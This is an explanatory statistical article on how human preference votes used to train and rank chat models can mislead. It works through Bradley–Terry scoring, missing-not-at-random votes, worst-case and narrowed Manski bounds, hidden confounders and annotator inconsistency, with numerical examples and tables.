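# Sensitivity analysis, partial identification and missing-data models for preference data

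## Preference data and the assumptions behind it

Preference data are records of people choosing between alternatives. In work on language models, the usual record holds a prompt, two responses to it and one person's vote. Developers use large collections of these records to train and rank chat models. Both uses reduce the votes to numbers, such as a score for each response or the share of comparisons that one model wins. Those numbers describe what people prefer only under assumptions about who voted, what the voters saw and why other people did not vote. Partial identification, sensitivity analysis and missing-data modelling are statistical methods for cases where such assumptions are in doubt. Researchers in econometrics, epidemiology and survey statistics developed these methods, mostly well before chat models existed.

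### From votes to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. A participant asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the participant preferred that answer. This is one preference comparison, a record that a person saw two responses to one prompt and chose one.

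PRISM also stores demographic details about its participants, but other collections often hold less. LMArena (2025), a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, released 140,000 conversations in a table with one row per vote. Each row gives the two models, the conversation, a session identifier, some topic tags and the outcome, which can be a preference for one model, a tie or a verdict that both responses were bad. The site's list of key fields doesn't include a voter identifier, although an earlier release from LMSYS, the group where the site began, had one. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), analysts typically get the prompt, the responses and the label, and often a timestamp, but they can't count on getting a rater identifier.

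The standard way to turn votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a number that nobody observes. The probability that a person chooses y over another response y′ depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(y chosen over y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, 50% of people choose each one. If the first response's reward is higher by 0.2, about 55% choose it, since 1 / (1 + e^(−0.2)) ≈ 0.55. If it is higher by 1, 73% do. Adding ten to both rewards leaves these percentages unchanged, so votes can determine only the difference between rewards.

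A reward model scores responses. It is usually a language model that outputs a single number, and developers train it on such votes until the chosen responses tend to score above the rejected ones. They then use its scores instead of human votes to train the policy, the rule (here a language model) that gives each response to a prompt a probability. This training pushes the policy towards high-reward responses, with a penalty for straying too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley–Terry formula. An automatic checker can often replace the votes for mathematics and programming but, as Liu and colleagues point out, not for helpfulness or tone.

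*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used preference data to train its production social chat models. Annotators ranked pairs of responses by how engaging they were. The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on those rankings and used its scores to guide reinforcement learning. Signals from ordinary users, such as thumbs-up reactions, played only a supporting role because they stayed noisy even after heavy filtering.

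Rankings use the same formula with one score per model instead of one per response, as Arena (formerly LMArena) describes in its *FAQ*. Because only differences between scores matter, the site has to fix one model's score at an arbitrary value (1114, for an old Mixtral model) and express every other score relative to it.

Real votes need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each time by 60% to 40%. No three scores can reproduce these preferences. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that the usual training method then finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data. The scores therefore depend partly on which comparisons were collected. In this example, the three scores are equal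 if the three pairs are equally common, but A scores higher than B if most of the records compare A with B.

### Choices that nobody observed

A vote shows what one person chose from one pair. Training and ranking also require knowing what people would choose from pairs they never saw. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, express this with potential outcomes, a framework from the statistics of experiments. Each person has a potential choice for every prompt and every pair of responses, which is the choice they would make if they saw that pair. Only the choices for pairs they actually see are recorded. A win rate is an average of potential choices, the share of comparisons in a stated population in which people would prefer one response or model over another.

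Recorded votes give that average directly if each vote is the person's real choice for the pair on screen and two further conditions hold. One is that there is no hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that affects both which responses people see and which they prefer. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical expertise. Experts ask narrower questions, which draw answers full of jargon, and they also like such answers more than lay users do.

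Suppose half of users are experts, and 80% of experts but only 40% of lay users prefer a technical answer to a plain one. If everyone saw this pair, the technical answer would win 60% of the time. But if experts are four times as likely as lay users to see it, they cast 80% of the votes, and the recorded win rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. An analyst who knows which voters are experts can weight the two groups equally and recover the 60%. An analyst who doesn't know this can't tell from the 72% that it is biased.

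The other condition is overlap, which means that every relevant case must have had some chance of appearing. This can't realistically be met for exact pairs of responses, because almost every pair is shown only once, to one person. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore require overlap in features such as topic, tone and length instead. Even this condition fails when some features always occur together. For example, if work questions only get formal answers, we can't learn from any number of votes whether people would like an informal one.

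*Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena's policy document, describes drawing public models at roughly equal rates, with extra draws for new and leading models, and reweighting the votes to correct for the resulting imbalance. Random assignment keeps visitors' tastes from influencing which models they see, but it doesn't affect who visits the site, what they ask, or whether they vote.

Reward models usually also assume that annotators share a single preference. As Liu and colleagues explain, the standard formula attributes all annotators' choices to the same rewards and treats disagreement as noise. Yet a win rate of 55% can come from a population in which everyone leans slightly towards the first response, or from one in which half the people choose it 90% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The win rate is correct for both populations, but the reward difference of 0.2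 that an analyst would infer from it describes a typical person only in the first.

### Votes that never arrive

Most people who use a chatbot give no feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, the developers clicked thumbs up or thumbs down on 0.6% of about 36,000 conversation turns. These were ratings of single responses, not comparisons, but in both cases the few people who respond may differ from everyone else.

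Statisticians classify missing data by why they are missing. Suppose we have 10,000 comparisons between A, an assistant's usual style of answer, and B, an alternative. Half come from programming, where 70% of users prefer A, and half from casual chat, where 50% do. A's overall win rate is 60%.

Votes are missing completely at random when their absence is unrelated to anything of interest. For example, everyone might vote, but a logging fault deletes nine votes in ten regardless of content. The remaining votes are then a random sample of the full set.

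Votes are missing at random when the chance that a vote is missing may depend on recorded facts but, given those facts, does not depend on the unseen preference. Suppose programmers vote on 20% of their comparisons and casual users on 5%, the topic is recorded, and within each topic the users who don't vote have the same tastes as those who do. Programmers then cast most of the votes, and A appears to win 66% of the time. Weighting the two topics equally recovers the true 60%.

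Preference votes are missing not at random when, even after accounting for all the recorded data, whether a vote is missing still depends on the unseen preference. For example, users who are happy with A might carry on with their work, while users who dislike it stop to vote for B. If 60% of users prefer A, but only 5% of them vote, compared with 10% of those who prefer B, A's recorded win rate drops to 43%. Weighting by topic barely changes it.

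| Why votes are missing | Recorded win rate of A | After equal weighting of topics | Win rate among all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| At random, given the topic | 66% | 60% | 60% |
| Not at random | 43% | 44% | 60% |

The analyst could not detect the problem in the bottom row from the recorded votes. A different population, in which 54% of programmers and 33% of casual users prefer A and votes are missing at random, would produce the same records. This is why Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, call the missing-at-random assumption untestable. It concerns values that nobody has, so analysts have to justify it with background knowledge.

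Researchers disagree about how often that case succeeds. Bhaskaran and Smeeth, who write about medical records, think researchers give up on the assumption too quickly, because a gap that looks systematic may disappear among patients of the same age, sex and medical history. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, considers the assumption rarely credible outside ideal randomised experiments. Manski's view seems to fit preference data better. A clinic knows a good deal about each patient, whereas a voting site may know little about a voter beyond the conversation, and irritation with an answer is an obvious reason to vote.

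### Why more votes do not close the gap

Collecting more votes reduces only one of the two kinds of uncertainty here. This is sampling uncertainty, which arises because a limited number of votes are drawn by chance, and a confidence interval measures it. In the bottom row of the table, 300 of the 700 voters chose A, so the 95% confidence interval for A's share among voters is roughly 39% to 47%. With a hundred times as many comparisons and the same voting habits, the interval shrinks to between 42.5% and 43.2%, but the win rate among all users is still 60%, far outside it.

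Identification concerns what would remain unknown even with unlimited data of the same kind. The identified set contains every value of the target quantity that is compatible with such data and the stated assumptions. If it contains more than one value, the quantity is only partially identified. Molinari (2020) calls these values observationally equivalent in the review *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*. The two populations above that produce identical votes are equivalent in the same sense.

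In the example, 93% of users are silent. With no assumption about them, they might all prefer B or all prefer A, so the win rate of A could lie anywhere from 3% to 96%. A hundredfold increase in traffic would not narrow this range, because the number of silent users would grow in proportion to the number of votes. Manski's remedy is to collect better data, such as answers from some of the people who would normally stay silent.

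Published rankings mostly address sampling error. The code in LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes ratings and 95% confidence intervals from three columns, which hold the two model names and the winner. For Gemini 2.5 Pro it gave a rating of 1124, with an interval from 1118 to 1131. The interval is a fair account of chance variation in the votes, but the three columns have no information about people who left without voting. Arena's *FAQ* states that more votes make the leaderboard more reliable and more representative. More votes do reduce sampling error, but they make the leaderboard more representative only if they come from the sort of people who were absent before.

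Whether sampling uncertainty or the identification problem deserves more attention depends on the amount of data. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026), a paper on choosing between treatments, addresses both at once, but lets the analyst set aside sampling uncertainty when data are abundant and the identification problem when data are scarce. A ranking site with hundreds of thousands of votes is closer to the abundant case.

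### Three ways to proceed

Bounds are the most cautious tool. The analyst reports the whole range of values that fit the data, such as the 3% to 96% above, and narrows it only with assumptions that most readers would accept.

A sensitivity parameter is a number that specifies how far an assumption may fail. In the example, it could be the voting rate of people who prefer B divided by that of people who prefer A, within each topic. A ratio of 1 means that votes are missing at random and gives a win rate of 44% for A. Allowing any ratio from one half to 2 gives win rates from 28% to 60%. An analyst can treat a hidden confounder similarly, by stating how strongly it may affect what people see and what they choose.

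Missing-data models also describe why feedback is missing, using an equation for the probability that a person votes, given the recorded facts and, where necessary, the unseen preference. If the equation is right and the data are rich enough, the result can be a single number rather than a range.

Sensitivity parameters and missing-data models both narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, not by using more votes. Inference becomes less credible as its assumptions get stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. Anyone who reports 28% to 60% instead of 3% to 96% has to explain why people who prefer B could not be three times as likely to vote as people who prefer A.

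## Choosing the quantity to estimate and finding the assumption that fails

### Writing down the estimand

An analysis of preference data should start with its estimand, the exact quantity to estimate. "How good is model A?" is too vague, because two analysts could reach different correct answers from the same votes. A usable estimand specifies whose preferences count, which prompts they concern, which responses people compare and what makes one response better than another.

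*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the choice of prompts explicit by defining the target win rate as a weighted average:

μ = Σ p(x) π(x)

Here π(x) is the probability that a person prefers the model's response to prompt x, and p(x) is the weight of that prompt. If a model wins 90% of the time on one prompt and 60% on another, and the prompts have equal weight, its target win rate is 75%. If the second prompt is four times as common as the first among the users of interest, the target is 66%.

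Rankings also need weights for the pairs of models. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) gives every pair equal weight, so the target stays fixed even when the site changes which pairs it shows. If people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the target is the set of scores that fits best under those equal weights, regardless of which comparisons were common in the data.

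Win rates can be defined without the formula. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) studies policies that generate several responses and return the one with the highest estimated reward. For preference data, it estimates the probability that people prefer the returned response to an ordinary one from a stated reference model. This probability is meaningful even if no set of rewards could explain the votes.

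Changing the definition of "better" can reverse a conclusion. Suppose 60% of users get a benefit of 0.6 from response A and 0.5 from response B, while the other 40% get 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B. If everyone votes for the response that benefits them more, A wins with 60% of the votes. But the average benefit is 0.44 for A and 0.62 for B. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) takes average benefit as the goal and measures how far short of it methods based on pairwise votes can fall in the worst case, even with unlimited votes. An analyst who wants to maximise average benefit therefore has an identification problem even when no votes are missing, because a vote doesn't record how much the choice matters to the voter.

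### Tracing the path from user to vote

The next step is to draw how a vote comes about. The causal diagram of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar has two paths that start from the user:

user's context → prompt → two responses → two rewards → vote

user's context → two rewards → vote

The context could be the user's expertise or their objective in the conversation. The data usually contain only the prompt, the responses and the vote, so the analyst should mark the context and the rewards as unrecorded. An unrecorded variable with arrows into both what people see and what they prefer is a hidden confounder, as in the earlier example of medical experts. If the developer assigns prompts at random, the arrow from context to prompt disappears, though the context may still affect the rewards.

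For chatbot feedback, the diagram also needs a variable for whether the vote reaches the dataset. An arrow from the user's preference to this variable means that votes are missing not at random.

Some variables that researchers call confounders are observed. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward model gave higher scores to longer responses, and drew length as a confounder in an early diagram of this kind. Length is easy to measure, so an analyst can compare responses of similar length, but nobody can do the same with expertise if the dataset doesn't contain it.

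Kobalczyk and van der Schaar state the three conditions from the previous section formally. Write L(x; y, y′) for a person's potential choice, equal to 1 if they would choose y over y′ for prompt x. Under consistency, the recorded vote L equals this potential choice for the comparison on screen. Unconfoundedness, the absence of hidden confounders, makes potential choices independent of which prompt and responses the person gets. Positivity is overlap for exact texts. Together they imply

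E[L(x; y, y′)] = E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′].

The left side is the share of the whole population that would choose y. The right side is the share that chose y among people who saw this pair. Unconfoundedness makes those people representative of the population, positivity ensures that some people saw the pair, and consistency lets us use their recorded votes. If 60% of the people who saw the pair chose y, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a reward difference of log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

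If the context is recorded, the same argument works within each group of users, as long as each group could have seen every comparison. If we require overlap only in features of the texts, as described earlier, we must also assume sufficiency, which means that the features capture everything about the texts that affects the reward. They have to include features of the prompt, because the ideal length for a summary may be wrong for a story. Sufficiency and overlap are hard to satisfy together, because a longer list of features is more likely to be sufficient, but more of its combinations will be rare or absent.

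Rare combinations can reduce a reward model's accuracy even when none is entirely absent. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated preferences from a known reward, one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following. They trained each reward model on 15,000 comparisons and varied the correlation between the two features. They then tested the models on pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. Accuracy on these pairs was 64.5% when the features were uncorrelated in training, 59.7% at a correlation of 0.6 and 57.8% at 0.9. On new pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy stayed between 67% and 70%. The correlation in the full source dataset, UltraFeedback, is 0.63. More data would eventually solve this problem, because informative pairs still occur. If the correlation were perfect, there would be no such pairs, and the relative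 importance of the two features would be unidentified.

### Prompts that match the user's objective

A second experiment tested what happens when users' objectives influence their prompts. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two parts. In one part, annotators wrote ordinary requests and chose the more helpful response. In the other, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The dataset reverses that second choice, so the less harmful response counts as preferred. The original annotators did not judge responses to provocative prompts for helpfulness, but other researchers had added synthetic labels that did, along with labels that judged responses to ordinary requests for harmlessness.

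With both sets of labels, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar could control ρ, the share of training examples in which the prompt type matched the objective. The prompt type was random at ρ = 0.5 and always matched the objective at ρ = 1.0, as in the original dataset. Each of the six training sets had 30,000 comparisons, split equally between the objectives. The reward models received the objective for each comparison but not the prompt type.

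The Base model took the objective as an input alongside a numerical representation of the text. The Multihead model computed a shared set of features from the text, then used a separate scoring component for each objective. The Adversarial model added a network trained to predict the objective from the shared features, and training penalised features that made the objective easy to predict. This was meant to remove information about the prompt type while keeping whatever affected the preference.

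| ρ in training | Mismatched: Base | Mismatched: Multihead | Mismatched: Adversarial | Matched: Base | Matched: Multihead | Matched: Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
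| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

The table gives accuracy on unseen comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The Adversarial model was the best of the three on mismatched comparisons up to ρ = 0.9, but the worst at ρ = 1.0. At ρ = 1.0 the training data had no mismatched examples, and no architecture could compensate for that. At ρ = 0.9, about 3,000 of the 30,000 training comparisons were mismatched, which closed roughly half of the Adversarial model's gap between ρ = 1.0 and ρ = 0.5.

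Developers usually test a reward model on votes that they collected in the same way as the training data, and the matched columns show that such a test can miss a failure. At ρ = 1.0, the test would give the Adversarial model 68.4%, its joint highest score, although its performance on mismatched prompts was close to guessing.

The experiment is better evidence about overlap than about hidden confounding, because the models were told each user's objective, which real users rarely state. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking voters for their reasons or inferring objectives from background information, but they didn't test either.

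### Whether a vote records a preference

Consistency assumes that a person has a definite potential choice, or at least a stable probability of making it. Some votes may meet neither condition. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found a PRISM participant who scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Of 44 cases in which someone's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they judged 25 to be non-attitudes, meaning answers with no preference behind them, and 14 to be preferences constructed on the spot. These counts don't show how common non-attitudes are, because the sample contained only inconsistent answers and the classification relied on the researchers' view of what someone could plausibly prefer.

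Wording also affects ratings. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of these prompts that made essentially the same request in different words. In 47 of 281 cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person rated one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and the other version 0.

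Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects aggregate results. For each annotator, they compared the variance of ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the variance within random groups of that annotator's ratings. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points.

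The 13.19 points are the difference between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the annotators. Keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half as much, or 6.6 points. In the detailed results, which simulate panels of five annotators, 17 classifications changed when the panels came from the more consistent half and 11 when they came from the less consistent half. If the percentage is out of all 150 prompts, filtering changed 11% of classifications, and the published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined, 28 of 150. PluriHarms also concentrates on borderline prompts, whose classifications change easily.

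The measure of inconsistency is also open to question, because prompts about privacy range from harmless to dangerous, and an annotator who distinguishes carefully between them can look less consistent than one who rates them all 80. The less consistent annotators also tended to see less harm. Excluding them may reduce noise, but it also removes a more permissive group, which changes whose preferences the estimand describes. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

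Evidence from pairwise choices points to weak preferences as the main problem. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated the same comparisons after three days. Their "slightly better" votes were so inconsistent that the researchers used only "much better" votes to test models. This makes the test cleaner but narrows the estimand to comparisons about which people feel strongly. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between responses and sometimes showed them the rejected response as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of 200 such swaps. The swaps came after the votes, so this doesn't prove that the votes were wrong, but it suggests that people often have only a weak grasp of what they chose and why.

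### Shifts that many raters share

Random inconsistency tends to average out across many votes, but a shift in the same direction across annotators does not. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could change what annotators prefer, for example by making immediate emotional validation more appealing. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but there are no results yet. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who do related but different work.

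The hypothesis is worth testing because training can magnify a small shift in votes. Suppose 20% of votes come from people under strain, and strain raises their probability of choosing a validating response by 15 percentage points. The validating response's overall win rate then rises by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points. If it would otherwise have been 50%, the reward difference rises from 0 to log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. If λ is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model, the ideal policy's odds of giving the validating response are multiplied by exp(0.12/λ). With λ = 0.1, an illustrative value, the odds more than triple.

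Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the 3 points. Shared conditions can also make the result less precise than it looks. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between votes within a group is 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

An audit could look for votes that drift during a session, change suddenly after new instructions, or vary with the recent share of distressing prompts. It would have to account for changes in topics, models and instructions, which could produce the same patterns. Session-level checks also need rater identifiers, which many datasets lack. The proposal's public version measures emotional style in the outputs of three versions of one model. It could detect the predicted style but could not attribute it to the raters' state.

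### What diagnostics can reveal

Repeated comparisons reveal unstable votes. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Small samples can make a careful annotator look unreliable. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) traced most of the very low reliability scores in one of its datasets to people who had labelled few examples. Rewording a question or swapping the order of responses can reveal whether votes depend on presentation. Simple counts show which combinations of recorded features are missing from the data.

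None of these checks would detect an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative", because that annotator answers a different question consistently. Detecting the misunderstanding requires interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups answer related items.

Accuracy on held-out votes is a poor substitute for these checks. When Wu reversed 10% of training labels at random, a reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. If a bias also affects the held-out votes, accuracy may not fall at all.

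Ordinary preference records don't reveal hidden confounders or votes missing not at random, as the earlier examples showed. They also don't reveal a shift in rater state that affects everyone equally throughout data collection, because there are no unaffected votes for comparison. The table matches each failed assumption to a tool.

| Assumption that fails | What can reveal the failure | Tool |
|---|---|---|
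| Votes are missing completely at random | Voting rates that differ between recorded groups | Reweighting or filling in missing votes, if they are missing at random within groups |
| Votes are missing at random | Nothing in the recorded votes; follow-up of silent users can | Bounds, or a model of how preference affects voting |
| There is no hidden confounder | Nothing in the recorded votes; random assignment can | A sensitivity parameter for the confounder's strength |
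| Relevant features overlap | Counts of recorded combinations | Bounds for the missing combinations, or targeted collection |
| All annotators share one set of rewards | Several votes from each person | Models of differing preferences, or bounds on disagreement |
| Votes are stable | Repeated and reworded comparisons | Better questions, or a sensitivity parameter for the error rate |
| Annotators interpret the question as intended | Interviews and comparisons between groups | Clearer or separate criteria |
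| Rater state does not shift votes | Drift over time, if the shift varies | A sensitivity parameter for the shift, or votes collected under different conditions |
| The data determine a single reward function | Different rewards that fit the votes equally well | Comparison of policies across all those rewards, for example by minimax regret |

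## Bounding a win rate when some votes are missing

In the earlier example with 93% of users silent, A's win rate could be anywhere from 3% to 96%. Such limits are called worst-case bounds because they require no assumptions about why people stay silent.

### Deriving the worst-case bounds

Suppose a site shows 10,000 comparisons between responses from assistants A and B. Users vote on 6,000 of them, and 57% of the votes favour A. The estimand is A's win rate across all 10,000 comparisons. The law of total probability splits it into a part from voters and a part from non-voters:

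win rate = P(vote) × P(prefers A | vote) + P(no vote) × P(prefers A | no vote)

If q is the unknown share of non-voters who prefer A, this becomes

win rate = 0.6 × 0.57 + 0.4 × q = 0.342 + 0.4q.

The votes don't restrict q, the share of non-voters who prefer A, so it could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A's win rate is 34.2% if every non-voter prefers B and 74.2% if every non-voter prefers A. This range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the votes are missing. In general, if a share r of people vote and a share m of voters prefer A, the bounds are rm and rm + (1 − r), so the range is 1 − r wide.

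Manski introduced this analysis in 1989. The bounds are sharp, because every value of q describes a population that would produce the same 6,000 votes. Ties don't change the bounds if each counts as half a win, as *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) counts them in its analysis of Arena votes, because the extremes for a missing vote are still a full win and a full loss. For ratings from 1 to M, the width of the bounds on the average is M − 1 times the missing share. If 40% of ratings on a five-point scale are missing, the average could lie anywhere in a range of 1.6 points.

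Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, derive the same bounds by asking which voting rates could have produced the data. In the example, 34.2% of comparisons end in a vote for A and 25.8% in a vote for B. At the lower bound, everyone who prefers A votes, but only 39% of those who prefer B do. At the upper bound, everyone who prefers B votes, as do 46% of those who prefer A. Both extremes are implausible because some people with either preference will always close the page without voting.

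Real voting rates can be lower than in this example. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected 24,069 conversations in which users compared two models with web search, but only 12,652 votes. If each conversation could produce one vote, 47% are missing. One version of the model sonar-pro won 63.9% of its votes on average. If its conversations had the typical voting rate, its win rate among all users is between 34% and 81%. It would lose its majority only if fewer than 35% of non-voters preferred it.

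### Assumptions that narrow the range

The simplest restriction directly limits q, the share of non-voters who prefer A. If q is between 40% and 60%, A's win rate in the main example lies between 50.2% and 58.2%. A loses its majority if q falls below 39.5%, the breakdown value found by solving 0.342 + 0.4q = 0.5. This is 17.5 points below A's share among voters. Limiting q to 40% to 60% must be justified by evidence about non-voters, such as an earlier survey of them for the same product, rather than by the fact that it yields a clear winner. A related approach limits the odds ratio between voters' and non-voters' preferences.

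A limit on voting rates is often easier to defend. Suppose that, in the site's records, even the groups of users who vote most often do so on at most 80% of comparisons, and the analyst assumes that this ceiling also applies to people who prefer A and to people who prefer B. Then at least 0.342 / 0.8 = 42.8% of users prefer A and at least 0.258 / 0.8 = 32.3% prefer B, so A's win rate lies between 42.8% and 67.8%. This range is 15 points narrower than the worst case.

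The analyst can also assume a limit on how many votes are missing for reasons related to the preference, an approach developed in *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (2024). Suppose server logs show that at least half of the missing votes come from users who lost their connection. If those users have the same tastes as voters, only the other half are completely unknown, and the range narrows to 45.6% to 65.6%. In the paper's example, a monotonicity assumption alone put an effect between −0.00 and 0.33. Also assuming that at most 80% of the missingness was informative narrowed the range to between 0.03 and 0.29, which includes only positive effects.

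For a single win rate, monotonicity fixes the direction in which voters and non-voters differ. If non-voters like A at least as much as voters do, A's win rate is between 57% and 74.2%. If they like A no more than voters do, the win rate is between 34.2% and 57%. The first assumption would make sense if A were the usual assistant and people voted mainly to complain about it. But people may also vote to praise it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that people with extreme opinions, good or bad, are the most likely to review products.

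That evidence suggests a different restriction, that non-voters are more evenly split than voters. If between 43% and 57% of non-voters prefer A, then A's overall win rate is between 51.4% and 57%. However, weak preferences needn't be evenly split, since every non-voter might slightly prefer B and not bother to vote.

Bounds within prompt types can help, though not in the way one might expect. Suppose half of the comparisons in the example come from programming and half from casual chat:

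| Prompt type | Comparisons | Votes | Votes for A | Worst-case bounds | Non-voters within 10 points of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5,000 | 4,000 | 65% | 52.0% to 72.0% | 63.0% to 67.0% |
| Casual chat | 5,000 | 2,000 | 41% | 16.4% to 76.4% | 35.0% to 47.0% |
| Average of the two types | 10,000 | 6,000 | 57% | 34.2% to 74.2% | 49.0% to 57.0% |

The worst-case bounds for the average are the same as before, but we now know that most programmers prefer A, however the non-voters among them would have voted. In the last column, we assume that non-voters' support for A is within 10 points of voters' support in the same type. Without the division into types, the same 10-point limit would give a range of 53% to 61%, which looks like a secure majority for A. That range is misleading because most of the missing votes come from casual chat, where A is less popular. Limits within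 types are more credible when the types capture the main reasons why voters and non-voters differ.

*Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) extends this idea to data without natural groups by limiting how much outcomes can differ between similar cases. In preference data, similar cases must have similar users as well as similar prompts, because two users can send the same prompt and vote, or not vote, for opposite reasons.

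Randomly varying the voting page can narrow the range without any assumption about non-voters' preferences. Suppose a randomly chosen group of users sees a second layout, in which 50% vote and 80% of the votes favour A. These votes put A's win rate between 40% and 90%. If the layout affects only who votes, both groups have the same underlying win rate, so it must lie in both ranges, between 40% and 74.2%. Manski calls this an intersection bound. In his example, the survival probabilities for three clinicians' patients lie in the ranges 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true probability is the same for all three groups, it lies between 50% and 60%. The second range sets the upper limit and the third sets the lower, although the first range is the narrowest. In the voting example, the assumption would fail if the second layout also made A's answer look better.

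Conversations contain clues about users who don't vote. Chen and colleagues had language models estimate customers' satisfaction from customer-service transcripts, including those of customers who left no rating. The estimates can be inaccurate; the method requires only that, among customers with the same true satisfaction and recorded characteristics, they are unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. The pattern of errors among customers who left ratings then applies to the others, which rules out many possible values for the missing ratings. In semi-synthetic experiments based on real dialogues, this made the ranges about 89% narrower. For preference votes, the assumption could fail if talkative users vote more often and reveal their opinions more clearly, because the model would then make fewer mistakes about voters than about non-voters.

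### Rankings that are only partly ordered

A ranking needs several win rates, and missing votes may leave some of them on both sides of 50%. Suppose three models meet in pairs, with 10,000 comparisons and 6,000 votes per pair:

| Pair | Votes for the first model | Worst-case bounds | Non-voters between 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 57% | 34.2% to 74.2% | 50.2% to 58.2% |
| A against C | 74% | 44.4% to 84.4% | 60.4% to 68.4% |
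| B against C | 52% | 31.2% to 71.2% | 47.2% to 55.2% |

*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* treats a model as preferred when its target win rate exceeds one half. By this rule, the worst-case bounds don't determine the order of any pair. Limiting the win rate among non-voters to between 40% and 60% puts A above both B and C but leaves the order of B and C open. An accurate leaderboard would put A first and leave B and C unranked relative to each other. The recorded votes alone would rank B second, although the data are compatible with C winning 52.8% of its comparisons with B.

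The worst-case bounds can establish a majority only if the leading model's votes exceed half of all comparisons, including those without a vote. With a voting rate of 60%, it needs more than 83% of the votes. At Search Arena's rate, it would need 95%. If fewer than half of the comparisons get a vote, even a unanimous vote isn't enough.

The Bradley–Terry model would complete the ranking in this example. In this model, the reward difference between B and C equals the difference between A and C minus the difference between A and B. The A–C difference is at least log(0.604 / 0.396) = 0.42, and the A–B difference is at most log(0.582 / 0.418) = 0.33. B's reward therefore exceeds C's by at least 0.09, so B's win rate against C is at least 52.3%. But if preferences can form a cycle, as in the earlier example, A's results against B and C do not constrain B's win rate against C.

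### Randomised tests with unequal response rates

Developers also compare assistants by giving each one to a different random group of users and asking whether they are satisfied. Random assignment makes the groups alike, but the users who answer may still differ between groups. Yildiz, Safyan and Harper (2019), in *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, simulated a product change that had no effect on satisfaction but raised the survey response rate from 9% to 15%. Two background variables affected both satisfaction and willingness to respond. Among respondents, users who got the change appeared 7 percentage points more satisfied.

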